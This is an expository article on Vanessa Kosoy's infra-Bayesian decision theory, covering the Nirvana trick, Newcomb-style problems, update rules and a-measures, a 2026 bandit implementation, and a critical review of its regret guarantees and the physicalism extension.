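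Kosoy's answer works as long as the agent never sees a wrong prediction. Another reader pointed out that if Omega sometimes errs, the agent will see that an error doesn't lead to Nirvana. Kosoy solved this by modeling an imperfect predictor as a perfect one plus random noise. With the 99% predictor, Murphy guesses, and then the opaque box has a 1% chance of getting the opposite of what his guess calls for. Nirvana still depends on the original guess, so an error due to noise has its ordinary consequences. In the worst case, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, the same as the averages in the original problem.

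The first reader also asked why maximin was the right rule. Kosoy pointed to the guarantee that the agent can benefit from any true property in its prior. But Nirvana depends on maximin in a way that the guarantee doesn't, because every policy's best case includes a wrong guess by Murphy. A rule that gave any weight to the best case would value every policy at infinity. An agent that assumes the best case needs an infinite punishment for wrong guesses instead. As Appel noted, combining that punishment with maximin would be useless, because the agent would expect infinite punishment whatever it did.

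### Agents that randomize

If the agent secretly tosses a coin to decide how many boxes to take, any guess has an even chance of being wrong. The expected reward is then infinite, so the agent will prefer tossing a coin to taking one box. Kosoy's basic construction therefore allows only deterministic policies.

Appel and Kosoy kept this restriction in 2020 and gave a second reason for it. A policy that uses probabilities assumes that the agent has a source of randomness that nothing else in the world can observe or influence. A deterministic agent can instead consult a random-number generator in its environment, and its hypotheses can allow for a generator that is biased or that a predictor can read.

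When Omega predicts the probabilities of the agent's actions, Kosoy replaces the single guess with a running test of Omega's accuracy. A hypothetical gambler bets in every round that the agent will take one box. If Omega gives this a probability of $p$, the gambler wins $1/p-1$ dollars when the agent takes one box and loses 1 dollar when it takes both. The bet is fair if Omega's probability is correct, so large winnings suggest that Omega is inaccurate. Kosoy then uses a series of models. In the $n$th model, the gambler's total winnings always stay below $n$ dollars. If at least one of these models is true, the agent can learn it.

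The gambler never loses against an agent that always takes one box. Under the model with $n=10$, Omega can give one-boxing a probability of 0.5 in at most nine rounds, because each of those rounds earns the gambler a dollar. Omega's probabilities must approach 1 quickly enough to keep the gambler's total winnings below 10 dollars, so in the long run the agent gets the full reward for taking one box. In other problems, the gambler bets that the agent will follow the policy recommended by functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT.

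If the agent tosses a fair coin in every round and Omega correctly gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, a gambler who bets a dollar each time will eventually be ahead by any given amount through luck alone. Every model in the series would turn out to be false, even though Omega is perfectly accurate. The sketch therefore needs a gambler who starts with a fixed sum and always bets the same fraction of what is left, because with probability 1 fair bets can't make that money grow without limit.

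### How strong must Nirvana be?

Appel and Kosoy considered two versions of Nirvana. In the first, Nirvana gives infinite reward, so Murphy will avoid even the smallest chance of it, but the infinities complicate the mathematics. In the second, Nirvana gives a reward of 1, the ordinary maximum, at every step from then on. This makes the theory more elegant and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer problems.

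For example, suppose a one-off counterfactual mugging has a 99% chance of the prize branch, where the prize is worth 0.5, and a 1% chance of a request for payment. If the agent would pay, a wrong guess by Murphy deprives it of the prize, an average loss of about 0.5, while Nirvana gives back at most 0.01 on average. So Murphy will guess wrong, and the model no longer describes an accurate predictor. Repetition helps, because an agent that pays in every round would expose persistent wrong guesses after about 100 rounds on average and then receive 1 forever. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020) uses infinite reward because a reward of 1 can be too weak when the agent is unlikely to face the predicted situation, or will face it only in the distant future.

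Even infinite reward for a wrong guess doesn't help if the agent can never test the guess. In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes. One holds $1, and a perfect predictor puts $100 in the other if it expects the agent to leave the $1 behind when it sees the $100. Suppose the agent would do this, but would take both boxes if the second were empty. Murphy can guess that the agent always takes both. The second box is then empty, so the agent takes both, as predicted, and gets only $1. It never sees the full box, so it can't prove Murphy wrong.

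A perfect predictor causes difficulty when the agent must accept a loss in a good situation to make that situation possible, but not when it must accept a loss in a bad situation to make that situation impossible. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* gives several fixes for the first case. The predictor can have a small chance of error, or the agent can occasionally do the opposite of what it intends, so that every wrong guess might be exposed. The theory can also count an infinitely small chance of Nirvana as enough to deter Murphy.

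One commenter took this failure as a sign that the agent reasons about the statistics of its environment rather than the logical consequences of its decision. Kosoy partly agreed, because an agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn. But she replied that her hypotheses do reflect the structure of the problem, so the agent should learn much faster than by pure trial and error.

The post also proves, more generally, that if the agent's hypothesis is a single environment that depends on its policy, the theory recommends exactly what UDT does, and if the hypothesis is a set of such environments, it recommends the policy with the best worst case. The result requires that changes to the policy in the far future have little effect on the present, which excludes an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will take one box in every round forever. On AXRP in 2021, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism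 "basically solves" Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar paradoxes. The theorem supports this for an agent that already has the right hypothesis, but it doesn't show that an agent with a broad prior would learn that hypothesis.

### From trick to theorem

Kosoy was not sure she liked Nirvana, and said she would be interested in a solution without it. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* later used "semi-environments", in which probabilities may add up to less than 1. The agent minimizes its expected loss, and missing probability has the same effect as Nirvana because it adds nothing to that loss. In suitable repeated problems, whenever Murphy holds the agent below the best achievable result in a round, the remaining probability shrinks by at least a fixed factor, so he can't do this often.

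Appel also changed his mind about the device, writing in a later comment on the 2020 introduction that it had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that "pops straight out" of the mathematics. A hypothesis can describe the whole course of events, including the agent's own actions. To work out what an action would lead to, one discards the histories in which the agent does something else. If no histories remain, Murphy has nothing to choose from, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so an action that contradicts the hypothesis gets the highest possible value. When utilities lie between 0 and 1, the discarded probability counts as a utility of 1.

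This derivation also revealed a danger. Suppose going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5, but a cosmic ray may flip the agent's decision and leave it with 0. The agent's hypothesis is a single distribution that gives probability 0.999 to going left undisturbed and 0.001 to going right because of a ray. Left then scores 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006, and right scores 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999. The agent goes right, mainly because it was so sure it would go left. By the same reasoning, an agent confident it would never launch nuclear weapons would have a reason to launch them.

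The remedy is to include, for each action, a distribution in which the agent probably takes that action. In the example, this means adding a distribution that gives probability 0.999 to going right undisturbed and 0.001 to going left because of a ray. Going right then scores 0.5005 in the worst case, while going left still scores 0.4006. The agent therefore goes right, because the reward there is higher.

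## Why did the design give way to infra-Bayesianism, and does the successor work?

The agent described so far chooses a complete policy before its first observation and then follows it. Because a policy has to cover every possible history, it is more practical to update beliefs as observations come in and work out each action when it is needed. A Bayesian agent can do this safely because maximizing expected utility under the updated probabilities leads back to the policy that looked best at the start. This property is called dynamic consistency. A maximin agent can easily lose it, and the attempt to secure it turned Kosoy's 2019 design into infra-Bayesianism.

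### The update rule of 2019

Kosoy's rule for updating a fuzzy belief $\phi$ after a history $h$ begins with the environment that Murphy would choose if he had to move before the agent:

$$\mu^*=\arg\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{E}}\,\min_\pi\big(\phi(\mu)-\mathbb{E}_{\mu\pi}[U]\big).$$

In this environment, the best utility the agent could achieve, plus the price Murphy pays for choosing it, is as low as possible. Now let $\nu$ be any candidate for what happens after $h$, and let $[\nu]^h_{\mu^*}$ be the environment that behaves like $\nu$ after $h$ and like $\mu^*$ on every other history. The updated degree of membership of $\nu$ is

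$$(\phi\mid h)(\nu)=\phi\big([\nu]^h_{\mu^*}\big)+\text{constant},$$

where the constant brings the supremum back to 1. In words, the agent holds the worst-case environment fixed everywhere except after the history it has observed, and varies only what follows that history.

Kosoy had admitted in an earlier comment to being confused about the right update rule, and this version didn't last either. In August 2020, Diffractor and Kosoy wrote that they "could find no good update rule for a set of environments" and gave an example showing what such a rule has to achieve.

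### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. There are two possible environments, and the agent assigns no probabilities to them. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

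When the coin shows tails, saying "tails" helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent should plan to say it. That leaves the choice of what to say when the coin shows heads. Before the toss, the expected rewards are:

| Answer if the coin shows heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is always to say "tails".

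Suppose the coin then shows heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 0.5, so the observation favours neither. If the agent updates each environment separately, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 for both answers, so the agent is indifferent. If it then says "heads", it is following a plan that guaranteed only 0.25.

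The separate updates discard the reward the agent expected if the coin showed tails. Given its plan, that branch contributed 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts back makes saying "heads" worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss, so the agent says "tails".

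The correct answer after heads therefore depends on what the agent would have said after tails. If it had unwisely planned to say "heads" after tails too, the tails branch would have contributed 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" after heads would then guarantee 0.25, while saying "tails" would guarantee 0, so the agent should say "heads".

Kosoy's 2019 rule doesn't break the original tie. In this example $\mu^*$ is an equal mixture of the two environments. The rule attaches every candidate continuation to the tails branch of that mixture, so it loses the connection between COPY after heads and COPY after tails. Both answers have a value of 0.5. The original plan is therefore still one of the best options, but the agent no longer has a reason to prefer it.

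### From sets of environments to infradistributions

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the missing information by pairing each probability distribution with a record of what the agent stood to gain elsewhere. The pair is called an a-measure, short for affine measure, and has the form $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a scale factor and $b$ is an offset. An a-measure assigns a utility function $f$ the value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$. An ordinary distribution has $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$.

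After an observation, each pair changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big).$$

$L$ equals 1 on the histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and $g$ is the utility of each history. The first component keeps only the histories that are still possible. It doesn't rescale their total probability to 1, so a distribution keeps more weight the more probable the observation was under it. The second component adds the expected utility of the histories that the observation ruled out.

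The agent then applies the same shift and rescaling to all the pairs, so that the guaranteed value is again 0 when utility is 0 everywhere and 1 when utility is 1 everywhere. In the coin example, the update gives both environments a scale of 0.5, with offsets of 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Subtracting 0.25 from the offsets and then doubling everything makes both scales 1 and the offsets 0.5 and 0. Saying "heads" is now worth 1.5 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent prefers "tails", which guarantees 0.5 after the rescaling.

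An infradistribution is, roughly, a closed convex set of such pairs, normalized in this way. It assigns a utility function the lowest value that any pair in the set gives. Fuzzy beliefs already had an offset, the penalty $1-\phi(\mu)$ that Murphy incurs for choosing an environment, but they had no scale factor. The 2019 rule also didn't let each environment keep its own value from the branches that the agent had left behind.

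A drawback of this solution is that, while a Bayesian update depends only on the prior and the evidence, an infradistribution's update also depends on the agent's utility function and on its plans for situations that never arose. Two agents with the same initial beliefs and the same observations can therefore end up with different beliefs if their utility functions differ. Kosoy later noted that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in 1993.

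The second change was to how hypotheses are represented, because different sets of environments can amount to the same hypothesis. Suppose a set contains one environment that always produces outcome 0 and another that always produces outcome 1. Adding a third, in which the outcome matches the agent's action, changes nothing, because Murphy sees the policy before he chooses and could already have produced either outcome. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore replaced sets of environments with belief functions, each of which takes a policy and returns the set of a-measures over histories that could result from it. Later writings call belief functions laws.

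Infra-Bayesianism kept much of the 2019 design, including the Nirvana trick, but dropped fuzzy beliefs over environments and their update rule. The agent still has a prior over partial descriptions of the world and chooses the policy with the best worst case, and the theory still measures learning by regret. Appel had meant only to collect Kosoy's scattered posts into a short summary, but the details didn't work, and the project took five months. The resulting sequence says it "supersedes all previous posts about incomplete models". A note at the start now calls the sequence's notation obsolete and directs newcomers to Gelb's introduction.

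Whether learning required the new machinery is less clear. When someone on the forum said the update rule had made infra-Bayesian guarantees possible, Kosoy doubted it and said good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. The regret bounds of 2024 and 2025 support her view, because their algorithms don't need to update an infradistribution. The rule matters most for an agent that replans as it goes.

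### The first implementation

Manish Aryal and colleagues built an agent that does update infradistributions, and described it in May 2026 in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. A general infradistribution contains infinitely many a-measures, but only its extreme points, which are like the corners of a polygon, are needed to find the worst case. The program stores those points and updates each one. The update is linear, so it never creates new extreme points.

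The program handles only stateless problems, in which the agent's action affects its immediate reward but not the situation it faces next. As a first check, the team gave the agent a single a-measure, which leaves Murphy nothing to choose. In four two-armed bandits, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

In the next test, an unknown process reset each arm's probability of paying out in every round, keeping the first arm's between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had paid more in every previous round, because past payouts don't help predict the next one. The Bayesian agents it outperformed were certain of one particular pair of probabilities. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform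 prior over the allowed range would also have chosen the second arm.

The Newcomb test put $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. With a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$, taking only the opaque box is worth $10\alpha$ dollars on average and taking both is worth $11-10\alpha$, so taking one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent switched at that point. But the experimenters had given it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it only had to compare the expected rewards of different policies. The test shows that the program can represent a reward that depends on the policy, but not that an agent would discover such a dependence.

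The most informative experiment was the trap bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about it. The table gives results for agents that always took the action they currently valued most.

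| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of disaster each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. If so, the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior usually kept pulling that arm until the first disaster revealed the trap. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution hurt its performance in the safe worlds, where its median regret corresponds to choosing the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds.

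The comparison also depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is. Once a Bayesian knows which arm pays more often, it values that arm at $0.7-10r$, where $r$ is the probability it gives to the risky world. The other arm is worth 0.3, so the Bayesian avoids the trap whenever $r$ is above 0.04. A Bayesian that gave the risky world a 10% chance would also have been cautious. Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs, hardly helped the Bayesian with the 1% prior, whose catastrophe rate was 0.645.

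Both agents also had the true world among their hypotheses, so the trap bandit tests a bad prior rather than non-realizability, the problem that motivated the theory. None of the experiments checks whether the agent sticks to its plan in a case like COPY and REVERSE HEADS. The team concludes only that the mathematics can run as a program for finite problems with few hypotheses. The program's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the team leaves multi-step decisions to future work.

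### Are the guarantees strong enough?

In February 2023, a mathematician who had spent three months studying infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy's mentorship published a critical review. The reviewer praised the treatment of Newcomb's problem but found many definitions and conjectures and few theorems. Hardly any useful property, the reviewer found, had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI, the standard idealized Bayesian agent, which considers every computable environment. The later regret bounds partly address this complaint.

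The reviewer's technical companion essay, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, raises a more damaging objection. Low regret means the agent does nearly as well as the worst case allows. If the world is more favorable than the worst case, the agent can fail to take advantage of this and still have low regret.

For example, suppose that an agent loses 3 points for each bad observation, and that one of its actions loses it a further point and achieves nothing. The agent avoids this action unless good and bad observations have strictly alternated from the start, in which case it takes it every time. Its hypotheses only limit the probability of a bad observation in each round. Under a hypothesis that allows any observations, Murphy's best strategy is to make every observation bad, so that the agent loses 3 points per round. If Murphy alternated instead,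 the agent would lose only 2.5 per round on average, 1.5 from the observations and 1 from the useless action. Under the other hypotheses, a long alternating sequence is extremely unlikely. The agent therefore has low regret under all its hypotheses, yet if the observations do alternate, it takes the useless action forever.

The problem goes away if the agent also considers a better hypothesis, the law "every second observation is good". Under that law, Murphy can impose a loss of at most 1.5 per round when the agent avoids the useless action, but 2.5 when the agent takes it. Taking the useless action now causes regret, so a good learner can't keep doing it.

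The law need not describe the world exactly. Suppose the observation is bad in every round whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square larger than 1), which is about 61% of rounds. The law "rounds divisible by 4 or 9 are good" leaves Murphy free in 67% of rounds, so he could impose an average loss of 2 per round. If the observations followed the square-free pattern and provoked the useless action, the agent's average loss would be about 2.8, so low regret rules out this quirk as well. The essay describes this as an improvement on classical learning theory, but expresses doubt that an agent smaller than its environment could hold enough laws to cover everything good that might happen to it.

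The essay illustrates the worry with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns and believes a malevolent god controls everything it can't explain. When the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, its day is going better than any of its hypotheses can account for, and its guarantee no longer gives it a reason to keep its hand off the stove.

One proposed repair adds laws that limit the average loss from everything else in the world. The essay argues that this fails. A limit over any fixed number of rounds is false in a world where good and bad stretches keep getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole discounted lifetime would make the hypothesis depend on the discount rate, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow.

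Kosoy replied that an agent touches the stove to explore, as chemists did when experimenting with dangerous substances, and that no agent can learn without exploring. The reviewer answered that this agent had already been burned many times and was returning to the stove because of the weather. Kosoy then granted that a regret bound doesn't rule this out, but argued that a natural algorithm wouldn't do it. For instance, an optimistic learner would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

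She also tried to find a stricter standard that would exclude such behaviour. She first proposed that the agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when the true hypothesis contains a little noise. She withdrew this proposal after noticing that two hypotheses, one more specific than the other, can both be true without any policy being optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never rule out every way in which doing so might help.

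This answers the objection for particular algorithms, but the guarantee is still as weak as the essay said. The weak guarantee matters because Kosoy's programme aims for proofs, not just algorithms that seem sensible.

The reviewer's other main objection concerned infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension in which the agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs. Its agents act as if no event had negative value, a feature called the monotonicity principle. Such an agent would agree to create a person and torture them for a century in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. It assumes the worst about places it can't observe, so it supposes that the same torture, but not the ice cream, is already happening there many times over, and it counts another identical copy of the torture as adding little or nothing.

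The reviewer argued that ordinary infra-Bayesian agents would reason in the same way if they cared less about each additional copy. Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything at all to be running unseen. Physicalism included that assumption because it gave the theory convenient mathematical properties, and she didn't know whether learning required those properties. She has since proposed a version of physicalism without the monotonicity principle.
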